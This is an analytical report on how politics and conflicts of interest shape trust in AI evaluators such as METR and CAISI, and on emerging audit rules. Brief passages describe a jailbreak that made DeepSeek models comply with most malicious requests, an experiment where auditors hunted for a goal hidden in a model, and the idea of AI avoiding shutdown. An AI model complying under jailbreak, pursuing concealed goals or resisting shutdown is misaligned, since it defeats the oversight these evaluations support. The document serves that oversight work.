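When the question concerns the real United States, Republicans express considerably more trust in AI regulation than Democrats do. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by The Washington Times, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners had at least some trust in the country to regulate AI well, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a similar pattern in a poll from early 2026. Only 36% of voters were confident that the federal government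 could regulate AI properly. The main groups with a confident majority were supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (57%), Republican men (55%) and people who called themselves very conservative (52%).

Pew found the same partisan difference in 2026. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and that more Democrats than Republicans held this view.

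This is roughly the opposite of what worldviews predict. Conservatives are more likely than liberals to say that the government interferes too much, and in the survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues they were less supportive of government regulation of AI. The obvious explanation is that Republicans now control the White House. If so, people's trust in a government evaluator such as CAISI could change after an election, even if the same engineers ran the same tests. Fox News describes the public's overall lack of confidence as largely unchanged since 2023, when a Democrat was president. The overall figure can't show whether the two parties have swapped places since then, because a swap could leave it almost unchanged.

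The size of the party gap depends heavily on what pollsters ask:

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is developing too fast** | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| **AI is advancing too quickly** | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
| **Require independent review** | 91% | 87% | Verasight |
| **Let the government block risky systems** | 83% | 80% | Verasight |
| **Government should have the final say** | 53% | 52% | Verasight |
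| **Trust the US to regulate AI well** | 36% | 54% | The Washington Times |

In the Verasight survey, 49% of all adults said the government should generally have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, 16% preferred the companies and 35% weren't sure. The last two rows show that Democrats were as willing as Republicans to give the government this authority, though far fewer of them trusted it to regulate AI well. These figures come from different surveys about a year apart, but they suggest that some people will accept an authority without much confidence in its judgment, perhaps because they like the alternative even less.

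Verasight also asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of the model in the dispute then in the news. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Republicans chose the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%. Verasight reports that Democrats also trusted the government more, although the administration was Republican.

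Many Democrats picked the government over Anthropic, though they presumably disagreed with the government about a great deal. That counts against the claim that people accept only judges who share their values. But Anthropic was judging its own product, which is a good reason to distrust it whatever its values. In the same survey, 43% of people thought that AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. People were therefore choosing between two judges who might be biased for different reasons. To find out whether values matter, pollsters would need to offer people two equally independent judges.

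### "Independent experts" and particular evaluators

People who agree that "independent experts" should test AI may not agree on which experts, because each person can imagine an evaluator they would like when a pollster uses the phrase. An organiser might picture a university scientist with no ties to industry, while a business owner might picture a private security firm with no ties to government. Both can strongly support independent review and still object to the reviewer the other had in mind.

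Most people in any group would probably agree that a professor at a leading university who belongs to the National Academy of Sciences is an expert. But in the 2011 experiment by Kahan and colleagues, participants disagreed when they judged a specific professor with a specific conclusion. Support for independent AI review could similarly shrink when people judge a specific reviewer. The surveys described here didn't measure how many people would accept any particular evaluator. As a hypothetical example, if 89% of Americans want independent review but only 60% of them would accept a given reviewer, that reviewer starts with the support of 53% of the public.

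Verasight did test the effect of a name, but on support for a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. It told a random subset of respondents that the proposal came from Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and left his name out for the rest. Verasight reports that overall support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, support was 59% without his name and 48% with it.

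Verasight doesn't say how many Republicans saw each version. If it was about 280, the margin of error on the 11-point difference is roughly 10 points, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. A politician's name is usually a stronger political signal than an evaluator's would be, and people were judging a policy, not anyone's expertise. Still, the result shows that Republican support for an AI policy can depend on who proposed it. As in the earlier experiments, the effect was only partial, since almost half of the Republicans who knew the proposal came from Sanders still supported it.

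The public wouldn't recognise the names of most evaluators. More than half of adults felt unable to choose between the government and Anthropic, which are both far better known than METR, AISI or Schellman. People in the field already argue about METR, but a typical voter would probably first hear of it in a headline about its latest finding. Being unknown may help evaluators, since politically neutral academics did well in the research on scientists' political posts. But it also means that the first politician or commentator to praise or attack an evaluator could strongly influence what people think its values are.

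### Experiments on audits

A few experiments have tested how people respond to audits themselves. The closest to the question about auditors' values is a survey experiment on public perceptions of AI audits, which had 3,002 participants and combined information about audits with a conjoint design like the one used in the seven-country study. People thought better of companies that had their AI audited, but gave less credit for self-audits than for external ones. The result doesn't show whether people distinguish between external auditors, or whether an auditor's politics could cancel out the benefit of its independence.

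Labels showing that an AI system has passed an audit can also increase people's trust in it and their willingness to use it. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and found this effect for both low-stakes and high-stakes uses. These labels are reassuring, but evaluators of frontier models sometimes have to convince people that a popular product is dangerous. Someone who accepts a reassuring label might be less ready to accept a warning from the same source.

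Research on elections has looked more closely at which features of an audit matter. After an election, officials or outside groups sometimes check a sample of the ballots to confirm the count. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, ran experiments with 2,000 Americans that varied how such audits were conducted and what they found. The way an audit was conducted affected voters' confidence much more than its findings did, unless it found exceptionally large errors.

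This result seems encouraging for evaluators, because it suggests that a well-designed process can earn trust whatever the findings. It also seems to conflict with the 2011 experiment, in which changing an author's conclusion had a very large effect on who accepted him as an expert. The two results may be compatible, since an election audit that finds a few miscounted ballots doesn't threaten anyone's beliefs about who won. An evaluator's finding that a model can break into company networks is most like the exceptional case of an audit that finds very large errors, where the findings may matter much more to trust.

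None of these studies reports how an AI auditor's values affect whether people accept it as an expert. No published experiment appears to have varied those values while keeping the auditor's credentials, independence and findings the same.

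## How officials, critics and researchers have received named evaluators

Most of the experiments described so far tested members of the public. Officials, company staff, journalists and researchers decide whether an evaluator gets access to a model and whether anyone acts on its findings. Their values might affect their judgment less, because they know more about the subject and have professional standards to keep, but they also have more at stake.

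### Whether training protects professional judgment

In the most relevant experiment, reported in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan and colleagues gave the same legal problems to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the American public. In one problem, participants had to decide whether defendants who left reusable water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. Some participants read that the containers were for immigrants crossing the border illegally, and others that they were for workers building a fence to keep such immigrants out. The law was the same in both versions, so people's feelings about immigration should have made no difference.

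The public's answers varied with their cultural values, but those of judges and lawyers did not. The law students were only modestly less biased than the public. This suggests that judges and lawyers resist this bias mostly because of their years of practice, though people who resist it may also be more likely to stay in the profession.

The judges divided along cultural lines on questions such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, as the public did. Kahan and colleagues concluded that professional judgment protects people from this kind of bias only in the kind of decision they were trained to make.

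If the same is true in AI, a security researcher should be fairly good at judging whether AISI counted its break-ins correctly, regardless of their views on governments. But they may be no better than anyone else at judging whether METR is too friendly with Anthropic. White House officials deciding which evaluators to trust are mostly answering questions like the one about METR.

Even on technical questions, experienced AI auditors may have more room than judges to reach the answer that suits them, because judges apply rules and methods that their profession largely agrees on. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI has nothing comparable. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised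 claims that an outsider could cleanly verify.

### METR becomes a political subject

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with ongoing, "employee-like" access, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. He named METR, a small research nonprofit, as an example of such an evaluator and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the proposal immediately.

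The timing was bad for METR because the Trump administration had been attacking effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration blamed the movement for promoting AI "doom". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the president's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of the movement. Anyone who disliked Amodei's politics now had a reason to look into METR, his preferred evaluator.

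Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics had singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

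METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said the research community has always been small and people who have worked at the labs are well suited to evaluating models. This is the usual conflict between competence and independence, and it is hard to see how any evaluator could avoid it completely.

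White House officials objected that evaluators were too close to the companies, yet the administration favoured letting the industry police itself, and one official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise. If independence were the only concern, an evaluator with friends at Anthropic should still be preferable to Anthropic itself. The officials may have disagreed among themselves, or they may have thought an openly self-interested company was easier to deal with than an evaluator that only seems neutral. Some may also have disliked what they took to be the evaluators' values, and cited independence because it was a more respectable objection.

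### What the critics object to

People have criticised METR's competence, independence, values and authority, often in the same article. The objections to its competence are the least political. METR is best known for a graph of the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark's design isn't good enough to justify the importance people give it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticises the benchmark for very wide margins of error and too few long tasks. It also said that METR had not tested two popular coding tools, until a commenter pointed out that METR had tested them and found no difference. It still calls the benchmark valuable and METR's work important, so a clash of values is unlikely to explain its criticism.

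A different kind of competence objection is that METR is too small for the job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR has about 35 employees, few of whom seem to work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges nevertheless calls METR's staff smart and praises its professionalism and candour.

Gyges' main objection is to METR's independence, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR also accepts free tokens, the units in which companies meter and sell the use of their models. Its website says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided tokens and access. METR's statement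 that it takes no funding from the labs is therefore about cash, and does not address concerns about gifts or friendships.

METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it has little need for a laboratory's money, but this does not settle questions about its donors. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof.

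The commentator Kevin Bass (2026) alleges that a foundation set up by the investor Dustin Moskovitz holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and funds most of the groups around METR, and that METR therefore can't let Anthropic fail. He concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". Even if his figures are right, this conclusion doesn't follow. A donor's investments could influence an evaluator, but much less directly than a salary from the company.

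Foundation for Freedom Online, a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, made the clearest attack on METR's values in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders. It also compares AI safety researchers to the people who studied disinformation on social media, and calls both a partisan class of "ostensibly neutral experts". A person's views on immigration have no obvious bearing on whether they can measure what a model does, but to a reader who dislikes those views, they are a strong sign that METR is on the other side.

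Finally, Gyges objects that METR has no authority. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic can ask METR to leave, and METR's staff know this. The objection would apply equally to an evaluator with perfect credentials and no friends in the industry.

| Objection | Mainly about | Raised by |
|---|---|---|
| **The best-known benchmark is poorly designed** | Competence | Witkin |
| **Too few staff** | Competence | Gyges |
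| **Friends and former colleagues at AI companies** | Independence | Gyges, officials in Curi's report |
| **Donors who have invested in Anthropic** | Independence | Bass, Gyges |
| **A chief executive with "fringe" political views** | Values | Foundation for Freedom Online |
| **Anthropic can end the arrangement** | Authority | Gyges |

Ties to effective altruism don't fit neatly into the table. They are partly about independence, because the movement's donors fund evaluators and some of those donors have invested in AI companies, and partly about values, because the movement has distinctive beliefs about what matters and how dangerous AI is. A critic who mentions these ties may mean either.

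### Value match or a shared worry about conflicts of interest

METR's critics come from more than one side, which suggests that people don't object to it only because it doesn't share their values. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes many of the same complaints as Bass, but he compares AI companies to oil and tobacco firms and asks how people would feel about evaluators funded by those industries' investors. He also examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that wants companies to give independent evaluators access, and finds the same people moving between AI companies, effective altruist charities and evaluators.

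People who are very worried about AI have also complained. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement is too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Some who fear that AI could cause human extinction say that evaluators depend on the companies for access, belong to the same social circle, and run tests that let companies carry on until somebody proves a danger. Others with the same fear reply that expertise is scarce and that critics should point to bad decisions instead of old friendships. These people share METR's concern about catastrophic risk but disagree about whether to trust it.

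This is fairly good evidence that the worry about conflicts of interest is sincere and does not depend on one set of values. The worry also fits METR's own policy, quoted by Bak-Coleman. Under that policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment", and several outsiders with little else in common apparently would.

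Their values still seem to affect which conflicts they notice. Two critics, for example, raise METR's connection to RAND for different reasons. Gyges is worried about a corporation, and sees RAND as a route by which money from Anthropic's investors reached METR. Foundation for Freedom Online is worried about the state, and mentions RAND because more than half of its funding comes from the federal government. The union organiser would probably be more troubled by Gyges' version, and the business owner by the Foundation's.

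Some critics also reject METR's position on AI. Bak-Coleman refers to "crank claims" that AI is about to destroy humanity, and Bass describes an "AI Doom Machine". Under Bayes' rule, someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely has reason to doubt people who keep warning about it, so disagreeing with METR may have made these two more inclined to look for conflicts. That disagreement can't explain the criticism from Williams or from people who fear extinction.

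The charges also imply opposite mistakes. METR should understate the danger of Anthropic's models if its friends and funders make it too kind to the company, and overstate the danger if effective altruism makes it alarmist. Bass combines the two by arguing that alarm helps Anthropic, because it makes the models sound powerful and could lead to regulation that suits the company. That might be true, but almost any report METR publishes would then confirm his theory, since a reassuring report would also help Anthropic by protecting it.

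METR's record is more useful against the charge that it is too friendly to AI companies. In May 2026, METR (2026) said publicly that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. This can reassure the organiser but may not reassure the business owner, because a critic who thinks METR is too alarmist would expect it to make such a criticism.

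A fairer test would compare evaluators with different values but similar conflicts of interest. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a large consulting firm that is one of its business partners and has no particular connection to effective altruism. People who care mainly about independence should object to Accenture at least as much as to METR. Transluce is another possible comparison. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which follows an evaluator standard called AEF-1, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. That seems a more direct tie than any Gyges found at METR, but METR has received most of the attention, perhaps because Amodei named it.

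This doesn't show what officials or researchers in general think, because published critics are not a representative sample. People who find a METR report reasonable rarely write articles about it. Critics also have reason to choose the objection that will persuade the most readers, and alleging a conflict of interest persuades more people than objecting to an evaluator's politics. Agreement among the critics may therefore overstate how much people care about independence and understate how much they care about values.

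### An assessment with most of the evidence removed

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said evaluators need expertise in frontier models and independence from the company, so they cannot own its shares or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

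The team's report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on November 5, though the work had begun before Amodei made his proposal. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff were at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to assess whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though its staff would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

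Readers could not see much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but said Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because readers had to trust METR's judgment about what the evidence meant as well as its honesty in reporting it.

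Redactions make any effect of values on trust more important, even when the company has a good reason for them. Suppose a conclusion based on hidden evidence is right 90% of the time if the evaluator's judgment is sound, and 50% of the time if it isn't. A reader who is 80% sure that the judgment is sound should think the conclusion 82% likely to be right (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5), while a reader who is only 30% sure should think it 62% likely. If both could check the evidence themselves, their opinions of the evaluator would matter much less.

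More access can make the problem worse. In October, METR had published a fairly light review of another part of an Anthropic risk report, working only from Anthropic's internal report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed that review entirely but redacted nothing. In November, METR knew far more and had a stronger right to explain what was missing, but it could show readers less of what had convinced it.

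METR contradicted the company despite the redactions. Anthropic published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. In it, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning.

Some readers accepted the main finding anyway. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the analyst Ben Lorica (2026) pointed out that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. He still thought the central finding significant. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who thinks advanced AI could well kill everyone, regretted the redactions but had few doubts. He wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential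 RSI in 2027* that the doubling "seems like what has been obviously happening". He already agreed with METR's conclusion, so the missing evidence mattered little to him. He also had other reasons to believe it, since it fitted public trends and what the companies had said.

People who saw only the news had less information. AP (2026) called METR an "independent monitoring group", a description that Gyges and Bak-Coleman dispute. But Bot Mutiny said in its headline that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. Two people who read about the same assessment on consecutive days could start with quite different impressions of who had made it and how.

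Cotra had anticipated this difficulty in September, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Cotra works at METR, so the objection to hidden evidence also comes from allies.

Mowshowitz was less forgiving when OpenAI announced its own arrangement with four evaluators in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of the choice of METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, but said their access fell well short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo, for example, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He evidently shares many of the evaluators' concerns, but he still criticized their independence and their terms.

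### Researchers who worry about different harms

AI researchers have long been divided among themselves. Some study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and poor working conditions, while others study catastrophes that more capable systems might cause. Most evaluators of dangerous capabilities belong to the second group, so researchers in the first might doubt them for reasons that have little to do with party politics.

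The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made an early version of the complaint in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). Governments and companies were turning to the young field of AI safety for answers. Lazar and Nelson argued that technical work alone wouldn't be enough, and that no group of experts, especially not technologists alone, should decide which risks count and whose values a safe system should follow. Their objection is mainly about values and authority, so a researcher could agree with it and still think METR's engineers are excellent at measuring what models can do.

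AI safety and AI ethics researchers have remained largely separate. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations took place within one community, and about 5% of the papers provided over 85% of the links between the two. A researcher on one side will therefore know few people on the other well enough to judge their skill, and may have to rely on a general impression of the group. This separation doesn't prove that the two groups think badly of each other, since most researchers work with people who study the same thing.

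Differences in knowledge could also look like differences in values. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is a basic idea in the safety literature that AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources and try to avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. They may have been unconvinced because they hadn't read the arguments, or they may have thought the subject too unserious to read about. Bak-Coleman's phrase "crank claims" suggests that some people who study AI's effects on society do see it as unserious.

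None of this work directly measures whether researchers on one side accept an evaluator from the other as an expert. The judges experiment suggests that they might on questions within their shared training, such as whether a benchmark contains enough tasks. They seem more likely to disagree about whether the benchmark measures anything important.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's tests of Chinese models raise a different problem, because CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreak, wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading narratives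 favoured by the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented CAISI's results as a contest between American and "adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His remarks were good evidence for anyone who already suspected CAISI of promoting American companies, even if the engineers had run every test fairly.

Eric Hartford, who develops modified versions of open models, responded to CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek. His *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) called it a political attack presented as science. He pointed out that CAISI had found no hidden malicious code, and that people who download the model can run it on their own computers without sending any data to China. Hartford is an American, so nationality doesn't explain his reaction. His support for open models and his professional interest in them were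 both consistent with his position. But his point about running the model locally is correct, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to use it.

Some of the findings were also less disputed than the argument suggests. DeepSeek's researchers had reported in *Nature* that same September that their model was only moderately safe without additional controls, and that jailbreaks made every model they tested more likely to give harmful answers. They considered the model much safer with the controls DeepSeek uses in its own service. Evaluators in the two countries therefore agreed about the basic weakness but emphasised different versions of the product.

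The question about political narratives is harder to settle this way, because someone has to decide which statements about China are misleading. A researcher in Beijing might accept CAISI's count of successful jailbreaks but reject its count of narratives. Chinese companies and officials would have commercial and diplomatic reasons to object to the report even if they thought the testing was sound, so their public statements wouldn't reveal much about what they thought of CAISI's competence.

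Sceptics of CAISI can check its jailbreak tests more easily than readers of METR's November assessment can check that work, because DeepSeek's models are free to download. A laboratory in China or anywhere else can repeat the tests without permission from CAISI or DeepSeek.

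## Rules that decide who is qualified to audit

Most evaluations of frontier models are harder to check than CAISI's jailbreak tests of DeepSeek, so regulators, boards and large customers need rules about whose results to accept. Clear rules might require an official to accept a report from an auditor whose politics the official dislikes. How well this works depends on who writes the rules and how much the rules leave to judgment.

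### Setting criteria, checking candidates and acting on the result

Formally accepting an auditor involves setting criteria, checking candidates against them, and acting on the result. California is building such a system. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two laws. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups, which will write standards for organisations that verify AI companies' safety practices. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The coalition supports these laws, and its team members testified at hearings on them.

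Values can easily affect the criteria. The union organiser would want the working groups to include someone who understands how employers use AI to monitor staff. The small business owner would want someone who knows what an audit costs a small company. The two would probably produce different lists of required skills. Firms that already sell audits also have a commercial reason to ask for whatever qualifications their own staff hold.

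Officials who check candidates can be influenced more by their own views when the criteria are vague. A requirement for "suitable expertise" leaves them much more room for judgment than one for "five years of security testing." Once auditors are approved, a developer that can choose among them may pick the most lenient. The rules may also require the developer to pay for an audit but not to fix anything the auditor finds.

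### What four texts require

Under the two-page White House Accord, each company should work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Desai has pointed out that the Accord leaves "independent" undefined. "As intended" is also a weak standard because the company decides what it intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that feeble controls met it.

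On December 3, the six companies that signed the Accord agreed with the government to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. They may therefore choose their auditors before settling the standards. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

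The White House also seems to have changed the auditor's job. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An assurance firm such as Schellman ordinarily checks whether controls operate as intended, but monitoring a model's safety takes people who can test models, such as METR's staff. A company could hire either kind of auditor and say that it had kept its promise.

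Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) reports that Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute welcomed the Accord but said it lacked independence, because the companies wrote the principles and hire the auditor. The article also notes that the Accord isn't legally binding.

Illinois's SB 315 has legal force. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law will require any frontier developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year to hire "an independent third party" to check its compliance annually, starting January 1, 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

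The law also requires each developer to write and publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Illinois auditors will therefore probably spend some of their time checking whether companies keep commitments they wrote themselves. LegiScan describes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan, which fits the polls showing that both parties support independent review. California's laws differ from the Illinois requirement that developers buy audits because they regulate who may sell them.

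The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice puts more emphasis on the auditor's working conditions. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, companies that sign the Code must ensure that "qualified independent evaluators" get adequate access, information and time. This is sensible, because even an excellent evaluator can't learn much in two days with a public chatbot. But the requirement's effect depends largely on who decides what counts as "qualified" and "adequate". The Code is voluntary, although signing it can help a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

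Evaluators wrote AEF-1 themselves, through the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent, including that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest". Evaluators complete a checklist to show how far they met the conditions.

| | Who may do the work | Test of independence | Who chooses the auditor | What gives it force |
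|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** | An "auditor or evaluator" | "Independent", undefined | The developer | A "morally binding" promise |
| **Illinois SB 315** | A "third party" | "Independent" | The developer | Penalties of up to $3 million |
| **EU Code of Practice** | "Qualified" evaluators | "Independent" | The developer | Voluntary, but linked to the AI Act |
| **AEF-1** | Evaluators who adopt it | No control by the developer, and disclosure of conflicts | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Voluntary checklist |

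None of the four takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. MINT reports that Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Auditors would then have one less reason to please the developer, but someone else would have to choose them, and critics could ask about that person's values and interests.

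### The dispute over AEF-1

Joe Bak-Coleman, who had already criticised the forum's ties to AI companies, reviewed its standard in detail on December 3. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he complains that the 19-page standard ignores a large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

Bak-Coleman's clearest example concerns jobs. AEF-1 includes a question about whether any staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month or hopes to join it can answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". METR doesn't seem to have hidden the talks, since Bak-Coleman's link for them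 leads to METR's own disclosures, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed them.

He also notes that AEF-1 doesn't forbid a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of the outside assessors working inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter policy for a similar problem in medicine, under which a panelist with ties to a competing company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected.

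Bak-Coleman has other objections, including that the standard is too lenient about family and friends, lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access. The last problem is the hardest to fix by disclosure, since almost every evaluator would have to disclose the same fear.

People involved in the forum had contacted him after his first article to point out that AEF-1 existed, but no detailed public answer to his second seems to have appeared yet. They could reasonably say that strict rules on past employment would exclude many of the few people who know how to do the work. However, some of the evaluators' allies agree with him on this point. Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing.

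If a rule only requires disclosure of ties such as a recent job, each reader has to decide how much the tie matters, and people with different values, such as the organiser and the business owner, may reach different answers. A ban on recent employees removes that decision. AEF-1 mostly relies on disclosure, so it gives readers better information but still leaves much of the judgment to them.

### What different groups mean by "qualified"

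Assurance firms want a system close to the one that already exists for accountants. Desai, who heads an assurance firm, proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of audit quality. She thinks a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the firm helped design the controls it is assessing. She also accepts that neither assurance experience nor technical skill automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

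An auditor at A-LIGN, another assurance firm, makes a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), arguing that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from cheaper rivals who cut corners. That is probably true, but an established firm that wanted to keep newcomers out would make the same argument.

AVERI puts more weight on access. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing partly by "deep, secure access to non-public information", which can include the inner workings of models, training records and interviews with staff. In an experiment described by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its training data. A team that could only put questions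 to the model failed. An evaluator's competence therefore depends partly on what the developer lets it see.

If a rule treats access as part of being qualified, developers could influence who qualifies by deciding whom to let in. In summer 2026, AVERI tested a partial solution on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. According to MINT, the test ran on specially protected hardware so that Google couldn't see AVERI's questions and AVERI couldn't see Google's weights. The protection was incomplete because AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and Google's own services helped verify that the hardware was secure. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score.

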